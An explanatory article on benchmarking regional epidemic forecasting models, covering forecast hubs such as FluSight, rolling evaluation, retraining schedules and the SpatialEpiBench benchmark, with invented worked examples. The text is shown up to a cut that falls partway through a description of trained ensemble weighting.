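# How to benchmark spatiotemporal epidemic forecasters: retraining, rolling evaluation and outbreak-focused metrics

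## What does a regional epidemic forecaster do, and what should a benchmark of it show?

Epidemic forecasting uses records of past disease in a population to estimate how much disease it will have in the near future. Health agencies keep these records as counts or rates, such as confirmed cases per day, hospital admissions per week, or the share of doctor visits that involve fever and a cough. A regional (or spatiotemporal) forecaster is a statistical or machine-learning model that forecasts disease in many places at once, such as every state of a country, usually for the next one to four weeks. Benchmarking these forecasters means running several of them on the same data under the same rules and comparing their forecasts with what happened.

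### The data, the forecast and the error

The data form a table with one row per region and one column per date. Here is an invented example with weekly hospital admissions in three regions. Centre borders both North and South, which do not border each other.

| Region | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 | Week 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 12 | 15 | 21 | 34 | 52 | 63 |
| Centre | 10 | 9 | 12 | 14 | 22 | 37 |
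| South | 8 | 7 | 9 | 8 | 10 | 13 |

Suppose someone makes a forecast at the end of week 4. That date is the forecast origin, and the model may use only data available by then, so the last two columns are still blank. The horizon is the time from the origin to the week being forecast, which is one week for week 5 and two weeks for week 6. Many models take as input only a lookback window, the most recent few observations. With a three-week window, the input for North would be 15, 21 and 34.

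The simplest forecast is persistence, which repeats the last observed value. From week 4, it forecasts 34, 14 and 8 admissions for both week 5 and week 6. The actual week 5 values were 52, 22 and 10, so persistence missed by 18, 8 and 2. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the misses, (18 + 8 + 2) / 3, or about 9.3 admissions. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared miss, √((18² + 8² + 2²) / 3), or about 11.4. Squaring gives large misses more weight, so North accounts for 64% of the summed absolute misses but 83% of the summed squared misses. Persistence does much worse two weeks ahead, missing the week 6 values by 29, 23 and 5, for an MAE of 19.

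Persistence is a univariate model: it forecasts each region from that region's own past. Another univariate rule would assume that the latest weekly change repeats. North rose by 13 in week 4, so the rule forecasts 47 there in week 5, along with 16 for Centre and 7 for South. The MAE falls to 4.7 and the RMSE to 4.8. But the rule still misses Centre by 6, because Centre's own record up to week 4 shows little sign of a jump. Admissions in North began to climb earlier, and an adjacency-informed model, which also receives a map of which regions border each other, could use that climb to raise its forecast for Centre. The example is constructed so that this works, but it may not work in real surveillance data.

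Many adjacency-informed models are graph neural networks, which treat regions as points and shared borders as lines between them. *A Review of Graph Neural Networks in Epidemic Modeling* (Liu, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes message passing as the core of the method. The network starts with a list of numbers for each region, derived from that region's recent data. In each round, it merges the lists of a region's neighbours, for example by averaging, and combines the result with the region's own list using weights learned in training. After one round, Centre's list reflects admissions in North and South, but South's list does not yet reflect admissions in North. After a second round it does, because the list Centre passes on already includes information from North. The number of rounds therefore determines how many borders information can cross. A final function turns each region's list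 into its forecast. Some versions also compute a separate weight for every pair of regions, and can in principle learn to rely on one neighbour and ignore another.

### Who uses the forecasts

Extra nurses, beds and supplies take time to arrange, so a few weeks' notice is useful. According to *Behind the Model*, an explainer from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), hospitals used forecasts of COVID-19 admissions to plan for surges by buying equipment, timing elective operations and calling in staff. For influenza, CDC also lists allocating antiviral drugs as a use of forecasts, and it describes the aim of flu forecasting as predicting when and where activity will increase.

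Christen, Ombajo and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing epidemic forecast usability for policymakers*, surveyed 143 people involved in COVID-19 policy across 46 countries and interviewed a smaller group. In Iceland, which had no modelling team inside government, a university group's projections helped officials justify a rapid expansion of intensive care. Planners in Madagascar moved ambulances based on daily forecasts, and in Malawi forecasts helped decide which townships got treatment centres. When respondents were asked which forecast quantities reached decision-makers, 79 of 123 answers included the epidemic peak. The researchers recruited through their own networks and social media, so the findings describe people already close to modelling.

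The places that want local forecasts often have the worst data for them. An official in Iceland told Christen and colleagues that the country's daily numbers go up and down "like a sawtooth". In *Assessing Public Health Capacity for Infectious Disease Modeling*, by Crouch, Allen and colleagues (2025), 23 staff of state and local health departments in Montana, Utah and Washington described a similar problem. Pooling several counties yields enough cases for a usable model, but the forecast then no longer applies to any one county, while a single county's low counts give predictions that people don't trust. One state informaticist thought policymakers were right to be wary of COVID-19 forecasts because "they're still not very good". A benchmark built only from large regions with smooth curves would not help these departments much.

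### Forecast hubs

Much of what we know about forecasters in real use comes from forecast hubs. *Coordinating collaborative infectious disease modeling projects with the hubverse* (Kerr, Borchering and colleagues, 2025) defines a hub as a central data portal that collects, analyses and communicates model predictions. A hub works in rounds, often weekly, and its administrators set the quantity to forecast, the regions, the horizons and the deadline. Each team then uploads one file per model in a common format to a shared repository, where time stamps record when the file arrived. Once the real figures are in, anyone can score the forecasts. No team could have tuned its model to the outcome, because nobody knew it at the deadline.

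CDC started FluSight, the oldest of the large hubs, as a competition for the 2013–14 influenza season. *Data-Centric Epidemic Forecasting* (Rodríguez, Kamarthi and colleagues, 2022) describes similar efforts for Ebola, dengue and COVID-19. Nearly two dozen hubs now use the shared software that Kerr and colleagues describe, including hubs of the European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control and a West Nile virus hub in California.

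The FluSight rules for 2023–24 show what an agency wants from a forecaster. Every Wednesday from autumn to spring, teams could submit forecasts of weekly influenza hospital admissions for the 50 states, Washington D.C., Puerto Rico and the country as a whole. The forecasts ran from the week just ended (horizon −1) to three weeks after the current one. Teams could also assign probabilities to five categories of change, from "large decrease" to "large increase". CDC's COVID-19 hub requires at least 23 quantiles, values that admissions should stay below with a stated probability, so that users can judge how uncertain a forecast is.

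Hubs then merge the submissions into an ensemble, for instance by taking the median of their predictions. In *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) analysed ten seasons of entries and found that no type of model was consistently best, but CDC's ensemble ranked among the top forecasts every year. Even a good ensemble can be very uncertain. For CDC's *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions* (2026), updated on 4 December, 43 groups supplied 53 forecasts. Using data up to 28 November, the ensemble put national admissions in the week ending 19 December at between 14,200 and 53,300, a nearly fourfold range. CDC also warns that ensembles may not reliably predict rapid changes in trend, which is when hospitals most need a warning.

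Hubs are a demanding but slow test, since a season yields about thirty weekly rounds. Entrants also differ in several ways at once. Some add sources such as wastewater to the admissions data, so a good score does not show whether the model or the extra data was responsible. A retrospective benchmark can fix the data and change only the model, and it can replay years of an epidemic in days. But its designers, unlike hub forecasters, already know how the epidemic went, so they have to write rules that keep this knowledge away from the models.

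### How machine-learning researchers usually test

Research on new model designs has mostly developed separately from the hubs, using a simpler test. For example, *Graph Message Passing with Cross-location Attentions for Long-term ILI Prediction* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) evaluated Cola-GNN, a graph neural network for forecasting influenza-like illness (fever with a cough or sore throat, identified without a laboratory test). It used three weekly datasets, covering 47 Japanese prefectures, the US states and the 10 US federal health regions. The paper split each dataset in time order, trained on the first 50%, used the next 20% to decide when to stop training, and tested on the final 30%. The test periods spanned between about two and four and a half flu seasons.

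This design keeps the test data later than the training data, treats every competing model alike, and requires training each model only once. But it differs considerably from what a health agency does. In the last test week, the model's weights are still based only on the first half of the record, whereas an agency could have refitted the model many times by then. An agency also acts on a new forecast each week, not on an average over several seasons. And it cares most about rises in cases, which take up a small part of the calendar, so a model that predicts every rise late can still have a reasonably low average error over the whole test period.

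Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) argue in *SpatialEpiBench* that evaluations often rely on simple chronological splits of this sort, which do not reflect real-time forecasting. A more realistic benchmark would show whether an agency using the model every week, with only the data it had at the time, would have forecast better than by repeating the last value, and whether this was still true while cases were rising.

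### The scope of SpatialEpiBench

SpatialEpiBench is an attempt at such a benchmark. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder, of Carnegie Mellon University, released it in May 2026 and revised it that November. Its main comparison uses 11 datasets, 9 daily and 2 weekly.

| Dataset | Step | Signal | Regions | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JHUcase | Day | Confirmed COVID-19 cases | US states and D.C. | 12.1% |
| CAcase | Day | Confirmed COVID-19 cases | Canadian provinces and territories | 38.2% |
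| AUcase | Day | Confirmed COVID-19 cases | Australian states and territories | 52.1% |
| CANpositivity | Day | Share of COVID-19 PCR tests that are positive | US states and D.C. | 0.7% |
| HHShosp | Day | COVID-19 hospital admissions | US states and D.C. | 0.5% |
| CPRadmissions | Day | COVID-19 hospital admissions, 7-day average | US states and D.C. | 0.0% |
| CHNGinpatient | Day | COVID-related share of hospital stays, from medical claims | US states and D.C. | 5.2% |
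| CHNGoutpatient | Day | COVID-related share of doctor visits, from medical claims | US states and D.C. | 4.5% |
| DVcli | Day | Share of doctor visits for COVID-like symptoms | US states and D.C. | 0.9% |
| NCHSdeaths | Week | Deaths from pneumonia, influenza or COVID-19 | US states and D.C. | 0.04% |
| ILI2019 | Week | Rate of influenza-like illness, up to the end of 2019 | US states, D.C. and New York City | 3.4% |

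The datasets vary by design. Case counts depend on who gets tested, insurance claims depend on billing habits, and death records are corrected after publication. The share of zeros also varies widely: more than half the entries in the Australian table are zero, and a model that forecasts smooth US admissions well may do badly on such data. Supplementary runs added Italian regions, hospitalisation rates for RSV (a common respiratory virus) in parts of 14 US states, and a finer map of 295 US hospital referral regions. Most of the collection is still American and from the COVID-19 years.

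On these data, Lyu and colleagues compare 11 spatiotemporal methods with 3 univariate baselines, at horizons from one day to about a month. Eight of the spatiotemporal methods are general-purpose: DCRNN, AGCRN, STGCN, GraphWaveNet, MTGNN, GTS, StemGNN and STNorm. The other three, EpiGNN, Cola-GNN and EARTH, come from epidemic research. DCRNN and AGCRN were first developed to forecast road traffic. Lyu and colleagues call all 11 adjacency-informed, which is slightly loose because several, including GTS and MTGNN, also learn links between regions from the data. The baselines are persistence, a small ARIMA model (a classical time-series method, here fitted separately to each region) and DLinear, a linear model that separates a series into trend and seasonal parts. Most of the methods did worse than persistence.

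Each dataset contains one signal, so a model that forecasts admissions cannot also draw on test results or wastewater. The only spatial input is geographic adjacency. Lyu and colleagues did not systematically study travel data, public-health restrictions or richer networks of contact between regions, partly because such data exist for some signals and not for others. Their comparison therefore tests whether knowing which regions share a border improves on forecasts from a region's own history. Travel data might do better or worse and would need a separate test.

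## How does rolling evaluation work, and what does a single split miss?

Rolling evaluation tests a model on past data by collecting forecasts from many successive dates, called origins, and giving the model only the observations that came before each one. This mimics how an agency works when it forecasts every week for three years, issuing about 150 forecasts, each based on slightly more data than the last. Forecasters have used the method for decades, sometimes under the names time series cross-validation and prequential evaluation. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, contrast it with fixed-origin evaluation, in which every forecast starts from the single date on which the training data end. Lyu and colleagues call rolling evaluation established practice and claim only to have standardised it for spatial epidemic models.

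### The procedure

1. Choose a forecast origin, late enough to leave a usable fitting history before it.
2. Fit the model on data up to and including the origin. For a horizon of four weeks, the last training example pairs the inputs available four weeks before the origin with the value at the origin. Any later example would need a value from the future.
3. Forecast every horizon for every region, and store the forecasts.
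4. Score the stored forecasts against the values that followed.
5. Move the origin forward, usually by one time step. Go back to step 2 if the model is due for retraining, or to step 3 if it is not. Stop when the series is too short to score the longest horizon.

For example, a 156-week series with a fitting history of 100 weeks, horizons of one to four weeks and retraining every 8 weeks gives 53 origins and 7 fits. The first origin is week 100 and the last is week 152, because a four-week forecast from week 152 ends at week 156.

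| Fit at end of week | Sliding history | Expanding history | Origins that use this fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1–100 | 1–100 | 100–107 |
| 108 | 9–108 | 1–108 | 108–115 |
| 116 | 17–116 | 1–116 | 116–123 |
| 124 | 25–124 | 1–124 | 124–131 |
| 132 | 33–132 | 1–132 | 132–139 |
| 140 | 41–140 | 1–140 | 140–147 |
| 148 | 49–148 | 1–148 | 148–152 |

A sliding history keeps a constant length by dropping the oldest weeks as new ones arrive, while an expanding history keeps all past weeks. SpatialEpiBench uses a sliding history, while forecast hubs leave the choice to each team.

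The step between origins and the retraining interval are separate settings. Here the origin moves every week and the weights change every eighth week. If the origin moved every four weeks, there would be 14 origins but still 7 fits. Between fits, the model keeps its weights but uses new inputs. With a 12-week lookback window, the model fitted in week 100 uses weeks 96 to 107 when it forecasts from week 107. Its four-week forecast is for week 111, 11 weeks after the last value it trained on.

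Each region gets 53 × 4 = 212 forecasts, but these are far from 212 independent tests. Each week from 104 to 153 is forecast four times, once per horizon, so one unexpected jump worsens four scores.

Observations that test the model at one origin become training data at a later one. This is legitimate because an agency would also have them by then. However, Hewamalage and colleagues warn that reusing them this way makes it easy to leak future data into training. For example, if a programmer scales the whole series by its highest value before starting the loop, every early fit uses information about the height of the largest wave.

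A single chronological 50/20/30 split of the same 156 weeks would use weeks 1 to 78 for training, 79 to 109 for validation and 110 to 156 for testing. The test still contains many forecasts, because the lookback window moves through the test weeks, but the model is not retrained. By week 156, its most recent training data is 78 weeks old, compared with 8 weeks in the rolling version.

Rolling evaluation can cover only slightly more of the epidemic than a single split. In this example it scores 56 weeks and the single split scores 47, because the 100-week history uses up most of the series. Starting at week 52 with an expanding history would give 101 origins and two full years of scores, but the early fits would use only a year of data.

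### When the test period picks the winner

The invented series below shows weekly admissions in one region over two waves. In the second wave, some hospitals report only every other week, so the totals jump up and down.

| Wave | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth (weeks 1–10) | 10 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 34 | 42 | 46 | 40 | 28 | 18 |
| Jagged (weeks 11–20) | 14 | 20 | 18 | 36 | 30 | 48 | 36 | 34 | 18 | 16 |

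Persistence and the rule that repeats the latest weekly change can both forecast one week ahead. The change rule needs two earlier values, so scoring starts in week 3. These are the mean absolute errors:

| Weeks scored | Persistence | Repeat latest change |
|---|---|---|
| 3–10 | 7.8 | 4.0 |
| 11–20 | 8.6 | 16.0 |
| 3–20 | 8.2 | 10.7 |

The change rule has roughly half the error of persistence when tested on weeks 3 to 10, but nearly double the error when tested on weeks 11 to 20. Neither rule requires training, so the disagreement comes entirely from the choice of test dates.

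Persistence does better on average in a rolling evaluation over both waves, but that average also depends on the mix of smooth and jagged weeks. The change rule beats persistence by about 3.8 admissions per smooth week and loses to it by 7.4 per jagged week, so it would have done better overall if smooth weeks had outnumbered jagged ones by more than about two to one.

Training adds a further problem. Suppose the forecast is the latest value plus φ times the latest change, so that φ = 0 gives persistence and φ = 1 gives the change rule. Write c(t) for the change in week t. The value of φ with the smallest squared error is

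φ = Σ c(t) c(t+1) / Σ c(t)²

On weeks 1 to 10 this is 400/444, or about 0.90, which correctly reflects that rises in this wave tend to continue. A single split would then freeze φ at 0.90 for the jagged wave, where the rule misses by 15.1 on average, far worse than persistence.

Refitting at the end of week 16 on an expanding history, weeks 1 to 16, gives φ = 0.16. A ten-week sliding history, weeks 7 to 16, gives φ = −0.08 because it excludes most of the smooth wave. The sliding fit has adapted faster to the new reporting pattern, but if the hospitals went back to weekly reports in week 21, the expanding fit would be closer to the right value.

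### The splits behind Cola-GNN, EpiGNN and EARTH

The papers that introduced Cola-GNN, EpiGNN and EARTH show how common the single split is. *EpiGNN* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reuses the 50/20/30 split and three influenza datasets from the Cola-GNN paper, *Graph Message Passing with Cross-location Attentions for Long-term ILI Prediction*, and adds two COVID-19 series. The series lengths imply the following test periods.

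| Dataset | Length | Test period | Time from end of training to last test date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan-Prefectures | 348 weeks | about 104 weeks | 3.3 years |
| US-States | 360 weeks | 108 weeks | 3.4 years |
| US-Regions | 785 weeks | about 235 weeks | 7.5 years |
| Australia-COVID | 556 days | about 167 days | 9 months |
| Spain-COVID | 122 days | about 37 days | 2 months |

The Cola-GNN paper reports 4.5 flu seasons of test data for US-States and 2.1 for US-Regions, but given these lengths, the two figures should be swapped.

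The influenza tests span at least two seasons, so the objection that a single split tests only one wave applies less to them. The larger concern for US-Regions is that no flu agency would run a model that had gone seven years without retraining. The COVID-19 tests, by contrast, cover too little of an epidemic. The Spanish series runs from 20 February to 20 June 2020, and its test period begins in mid-May, after the country's first wave had peaked. One of the forecast horizons was 14 days, and the 37-day test period has room for only two non-overlapping windows of that length. The Australian test period ends on 4 August 2021, about seven weeks into the Delta outbreak in New South Wales and before that outbreak peaked.

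Xie and colleagues ran each experiment five times with different random starting weights. The repeated runs show how much the results depend on those weights, but not how much they depend on the test dates, because all five runs use the same test period.

Results on their two COVID-19 datasets suggest that model rankings can change. For forecasts three days ahead in Spain, Cola-GNN had an RMSE of 138, against 165 for a simple autoregression (a linear formula applied to recent values). In Australia the autoregression did better, with an RMSE of 85 against 128. Xie and colleagues suggest that lockdowns and other interventions made regions behave differently from one another, which let a simple weighted sum of past counts do well. But the datasets differ in country, length and period, and one test period in each is not enough to tell which difference mattered.

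Wan, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested EARTH on US-Regions, US-States and Australian COVID-19 cases at horizons of 5, 10 and 15 steps, and averaged the results over five runs. They do not report the proportions of training, validation and test data in their preprint. Lyu and colleagues list EARTH, Cola-GNN and EpiGNN as having no rolling evaluation, whereas the three single-region benchmarks in the same list all have it.

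The missing detail matters when comparing numbers from different papers. Five weeks ahead on US-Regions, EpiGNN has an RMSE of 774 in its own paper and 1,136 in the EARTH paper. Ten weeks ahead on US-States, EpiGNN has a lower RMSE than Cola-GNN in the EpiGNN paper (220 against 241) but a higher one in the EARTH paper (298 against 283). The split may have differed, and the training settings did, since the EARTH experiments used a different optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights. Readers can't separate the effects of these differences.

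A shared fixed split lets researchers reuse earlier results. Xie and colleagues, for example, could copy Cola-GNN's published influenza errors into their comparison instead of retraining the model. A rolling benchmark can allow the same reuse if it publishes its forecast origins and stored forecasts.

### What changes during a long series

More origins cover a longer stretch of the epidemic, over which the share of infections reported as cases changes. Suppose a region has 3,000 infections a week and laboratories confirm one in three, giving 1,000 reported cases. Then people switch to home tests, laboratories confirm one in ten, and reported cases fall to 300. Infections have not changed, but a model that forecast 1,000 cases has a large error. Spatial models have an extra difficulty when neighbouring regions change their testing at different times, because a rule such as "Centre follows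 North by a week" can fail for months without any change in how the disease spreads.

Such breaks affect other data in SpatialEpiBench besides the case counts. Lyu and colleagues note that test positivity depends on both transmission and testing, so a rise may mean more disease or fewer tests on healthy people. New variants change the epidemic itself by spreading faster or causing milder illness.

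Economists call this sort of sudden change a structural break. Hewamalage and colleagues show why one can be so damaging for machine-learning models. In their example of a steadily rising series, models that used past values as plain inputs could barely predict values above the range of their training data. The Omicron wave of January 2022 took US case counts to roughly three times the previous winter's peak, so a model trained only on earlier waves would have had to predict values above its training range. Under rolling evaluation, the first fits that January have the same problem, but later fits include the new range, and the scores show how quickly each model recovers.

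A benchmark designer can also end the data before a major disruption. Lyu and colleagues end their influenza-like illness data in 2019 because COVID-19 disrupted surveillance and behaviour. This gives a cleaner comparison of models in ordinary flu seasons, but it removes the years when a flu forecaster would have had the most trouble. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how a model copes with such a shock.

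Early origins leave few training examples. A model with a 12-week lookback window and a four-week horizon gets 85 training examples per region from a 100-week history, but only 5 from a 20-week history. The shortage affects some models more than others. Hewamalage and colleagues distinguish local models, which have separate parameters for each series, from global models, which share one set of parameters across all series. With 50 states, a local model has 5 examples at that early origin and a global model has 250, although many of the 250 will be near copies because neighbouring states rise together.

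If scoring starts only once every model has a long training history, the benchmark leaves out early forecasts. For a weekly series that begins in January 2020, waiting 100 weeks puts the first forecast origin around the start of December 2021, so no forecasts from before Omicron are scored. With daily data, 100 observations take just over three months, so the benchmark misses only the start of the pandemic.

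Large waves can also dominate the average error. Suppose model A misses by 5 admissions in each of 90 quiet weeks and by 100 in each of 10 surge weeks, while model B misses by 10 and 95. Model B's RMSE is slightly better, 31.5 against 32.0, even though its error is twice as large in the quiet weeks. The 10 surge weeks supply 98% of model A's squared error. An agency may well care most about those weeks, but in a real series they might all belong to one wave, and the overall score would then mostly reflect performance on that wave.

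### Comparing models on the same origins

Some models do not produce a forecast from every origin. A seasonal forecast that repeats the value from 52 weeks earlier has no values for the first 52 weeks. If scoring starts at origin 30, its one-week forecasts from origins 30 to 51 will be missing, while persistence has all of them. If those weeks contain a wave that is hard to predict, the seasonal forecast looks better because its score leaves them out. Lyu and colleagues therefore require seasonal and persistence scores to use the same eligible origins.

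Failed runs create similar gaps. In SpatialEpiBench, GraphWaveNet exceeded the 24-hour limit on three daily datasets of doctor visits and hospital stays, and Lyu and colleagues mark those runs as timed out. GraphWaveNet's average over the datasets it completed would not be comparable with another model's average over all 11. Either every model's average should leave out the same datasets, or the model that failed should be penalized. An agency would probably prefer the penalty, because it can't use a model that doesn't finish on time.

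The set of forecast origins can also differ between horizons. In the 156-week example, one-week forecasts are possible from 56 origins but four-week forecasts from only 53. A chart of error against horizon would then mix the effect of forecasting further ahead with the effect of dropping the last three origins. The worked example avoids this by using the same 53 origins for every horizon. The Cola-GNN paper instead fixed the test dates, so every horizon has the same target weeks but different origins.

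### Scores by period

Because an average over all origins hides these differences, a benchmark should also report scores for separate periods, such as flu seasons, waves or the months before and after a change in reporting rules. For each period, it should include the number of origins and the error of persistence, since some periods are harder for all models to forecast. In the invented series, the change rule's relative error is 0.52 in the smooth wave and 1.86 in the jagged one. An agency whose hospitals now report every week would have good reason to look at the first figure, regardless of the overall average.

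Researchers should set the boundaries before they see the results, because it is easy to find start and end dates that make a favoured model look good. They also have to decide how to group forecasts that cross a boundary. In the invented series, a four-week forecast made in week 9 has its origin in the smooth wave and its target, week 13, in the jagged one. Grouping by target date shows how well models predicted each wave. Grouping by origin date shows how far an agency could have trusted the forecasts it received during each wave, including those that failed because conditions were about to change.

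Short periods give noisy scores, and good performance in one wave is weak evidence that a model will do well in the next. Still, a model that beats persistence modestly in five waves out of six is a safer choice than one whose whole advantage comes from a single wave, even though the second model can have the better overall average. Lyu and colleagues break down their results by dataset, horizon, signal type and outbreak status, but not by calendar period, so their charts do not show whether persistence won steadily throughout the pandemic or mainly during one part of it.

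## How often should models be retrained, and on how much history?

Every model in a rolling evaluation needs a training schedule, which sets how often to retrain it and how much past data to use each time. A longer history gives a model more examples, but some of them come from a time when the epidemic behaved differently. SpatialEpiBench applies one schedule to all its models, so the schedule could affect which ones do well.

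### The SpatialEpiBench schedule

Lyu and colleagues refit each model every 8 time steps on the latest 100 observations. Each refit starts from scratch, discarding what the model learned from older data. They train on the first 80 observations and use the last 20 for validation, comparing versions of the model on data it has not trained on. The lookback window is 12 observations. They train a separate model for each horizon, so a daily dataset needs 28 models and a weekly one needs 4.

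The researchers chose each network's settings, such as layer sizes, only once. They tried a list of combinations and used the ones that did best in the first 100-observation window for every later refit.

One training example pairs 12 consecutive observations with the value h steps after the last of them, so it spans 12 + h observations. A history of 100 observations therefore contains 100 − (12 + h) + 1 = 89 − h examples per region. If the last 20 observations serve only as validation targets, 69 − h examples per region remain for training.

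| Horizon (days) | Examples per region | Left for training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 | 68 |
| 7 | 82 | 62 |
| 14 | 75 | 55 |
| 28 | 61 | 41 |

Lyu and colleagues do not say whether they split the observations or the examples. Splitting the examples would leave about 49 for training at 28 days. Either number is small for a neural network, even one that pools 51 regions. Examples from neighbouring days also share 11 of their 12 inputs.

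### What 100 observations contain

A 100-day training window can easily contain no major outbreak. For example, a model refitted on 30 June 2021, just before the Delta variant drove up US cases, would train on data from 23 March onward. Those data include a small rise in April and then a long decline, but not the large wave of the previous winter. Within weeks, the model would have to forecast a steep rise after training on almost no examples of one.

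A hundred weeks of history is a little under two years, which is a problem for seasonal diseases. When a newly refitted model forecasts one to four weeks ahead, its history contains the target's calendar week only once, 52 weeks before the target. The occurrence before that is 104 weeks before the target, or 100 to 103 weeks before the forecast origin, just outside the window. The model therefore has only one flu season from which to learn what usually happens in that week.

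The retraining interval also depends on the time step. With daily data, eight steps is eight days, roughly how often an agency might update a model. With weekly data, it is eight weeks, a quarter of a flu season. A model fitted in early November would still be in use shortly before Christmas, when admissions may have multiplied, and its weights would reflect none of that rise.

The weights could be older still, because Lyu and colleagues do not say whether they refit a model on all 100 observations after validation. If they don't, the newest fifth of the history is used to choose the model but not to train it. A weekly model fitted on 3 November would then have its last training target in mid-June, 20 weeks earlier. At the last of its eight origins, 22 December, its four-week forecast would be for 19 January, 31 weeks after that target. The validation data would run from June to early November,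 so validation would also favour whichever version does best in the quiet part of the year.

A common remedy is to use validation only to choose the settings and the number of epochs (passes through the training data), then train again on the full history with those choices. This roughly doubles the computing time. The final weights also go unchecked on held-back data before use, which is a reasonable trade-off when those data include the start of a wave.

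Tuning only once has a similar weakness. For a COVID-19 series that starts in early 2020, the first window covers the first wave, when laboratories tested few people. The settings chosen on that window must still work for Omicron. Lyu and colleagues list small networks, such as STGCN with 16 hidden units and GraphWaveNet with 4 residual channels. Networks this small suit a history of 100 observations but may be too small to benefit from a longer one.

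EARTH also uses a matrix of how similar each pair of regions' series are, which is computed outside the retraining schedule. Lyu and colleagues computed it before the rolling evaluation began and do not say which dates it covers.

### The cost of replaying an epidemic

Refitting this often takes a lot of compute. A daily series of 1,000 observations requires 110 to 113 fits per horizon, or about 3,100 fits for one model at all 28 horizons. GraphWaveNet did not finish within the 24-hour limit on DVcli, CHNGinpatient and CHNGoutpatient.

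Those three datasets cover the longest periods of any daily data in the benchmark, which suggests that the number of refits was a large part of the problem. If one fit takes ten minutes and the limit applies to each horizon separately, a 1,000-day series takes about 19 hours and finishes, while a 1,400-day series takes 27 hours and times out. An agency using the same model would need ten minutes per horizon every eight days, so a timeout is weak evidence that an agency couldn't run it.

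### Doubling the history

In the benchmark's main result, most of the networks lost to persistence, perhaps because they had too little history to learn from. Lyu and colleagues tested this by rerunning five datasets with 200 observations instead of 100, keeping the lookback window, retraining interval and settings the same. They report the RMSE of the best method on each dataset, which was the same method both times.

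| Dataset | RMSE, 100 observations | RMSE, 200 observations | Change | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US cases (JHUcase) | 0.914 | 0.818 | −10.5% | DLinear |
| Influenza-like illness (ILI2019) | 0.824 | 0.811 | −1.6% | STGCN |
| US hospital admissions (HHShosp) | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0% | ARIMA |
| Italian cases | 0.646 | 0.646 | 0% | Persistence |
| RSV hospitalisations | 0.687 | 0.711 | +3.5% | Graph-free model from an automated search |

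Persistence has nothing to train, so its score on the Italian data could change only if the test dates changed. The study's ARIMA model estimates little more than a constant and one multiplier per region, and 100 observations are probably enough for that. Only the other three rows show much about the effect of the amount of training history.

The RSV result may reflect the virus's unusual timing in the US, where it almost disappeared in the winter of 2020–21 and then returned in summer. A 200-week history keeps that episode in the training data for almost four years, compared with almost two for a 100-week history.

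The test doesn't show how much the losing models improved with the longer history. On the Italian data, STGCN had an RMSE of 0.919 with the shorter history. If that had fallen to 0.65 with the longer one, the table would look the same, because persistence would still have won. No network overtook the best method on these five datasets, but that doesn't answer the objection that the graph networks had too little data. Scores for all 14 methods at both lengths would answer it, ideally with settings tuned again for the longer history. Even the longer history is only 200 days, less than seven months, so it often leaves out the previous winter. Lyu and colleagues did not vary the retraining interval.

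### Retraining in retail forecasting

The best evidence on retraining intervals comes from retail sales forecasting. In *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) tested ten models on two sales datasets. M5 has daily sales of 28,298 product-and-store combinations at Walmart, and VN1 has weekly sales of 15,053 products from online sellers. All the models were global, meaning they used one set of parameters for all series. Five were neural networks and five were simpler machine-learning methods, mostly based on decision trees.

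Zanotti scored the models by rolling evaluation over one year, moving the forecast origin forward one step at a time and training on an expanding history. The daily models forecast 28 days ahead and the weekly ones 13 weeks ahead. The retraining interval ranged from 7 to 364 days for daily data and 1 to 52 weeks for weekly data. At the longest interval, Zanotti trained each model once and used it for the whole year.

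On the daily data, retraining less often barely changed the models' point forecast errors, except for CatBoost, a tree-based method. Even a model that was never retrained lost less than 5% in accuracy. On the weekly data, retraining less often improved accuracy.

Probability forecasts were more sensitive to how often models were retrained. Zanotti built prediction intervals around each point forecast from the model's errors on held-back data. On the daily data, the quality of these intervals fell steadily for every model as retraining became less frequent. The decline stayed below about 6%, and waiting up to a month or two between retrainings was not significantly worse than retraining weekly. On the weekly data, performance first improved as retraining became less frequent, then began to deteriorate once models went more than about four weeks without retraining.

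Monthly retraining often cut computing time by 75% compared with the most frequent schedule. For a retailer of Walmart's size, Zanotti estimated that the cost of forecasting from daily data would fall from about $750,000 to nearly $250,000 if the models were never retrained.

Zanotti's explanation is that demand in both datasets was stable, without strong trends or drift, so a relationship learned in January still held in December. The size of the training sets probably mattered too, because each daily series had at least 730 observations and a week of new data added at most 1% to the history. In SpatialEpiBench, every refit replaces 8% of the history, and after 13 refits none of the original observations remain, so the model can end up training on a different epidemic.

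Retraining every model on the same schedule can favour some types of model over others. Zanotti's *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) includes two classical methods that fit each series separately, automatic versions of ARIMA and exponential smoothing (a forecast from weighted past values, with recent ones counting more). Both lost accuracy steadily as retraining became less frequent, while the global models' accuracy stayed mostly flat. SpatialEpiBench's ARIMA is also fitted to each region separately, so a longer retraining interval would probably hurt it more than the networks.

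The second study also measured how much forecasts for the same date changed from one forecast origin to the next. Retraining less often usually made point forecasts steadier. Hospital planners would probably value this, since it is hard to plan when the forecast for a given week jumps after every refit.

### Do these results carry over to epidemics?

Two studies of real epidemic data suggest that they carry over only in part. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) examines how much recent history to use when combining forecasts. It recombined the forecasts that teams had submitted to CDC's FluSight hub in three seasons. CDC's operational ensemble is the equally weighted median of the submissions. The study's trained ensembles instead gave more weight to models that had done well in the previous 2, 4 or 6 weeks.

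The researchers measured this with the weighted interval score (WIS), which is lower, and therefore better, when prediction intervals are narrow and contain the outcome. Each model's weight was proportional to exp(−θr), where r is its recent WIS divided by that of a simple baseline and θ sets how strongly the ensemble favours good models. All models get equal weight when θ = 0, while at θ = 5 a model with r = 0.8 gets 2.7 times the weight of a model with r = 1. Each week, the researchers picked the θ that would have worked best in the training window and capped each model's weight at 30% of the total.

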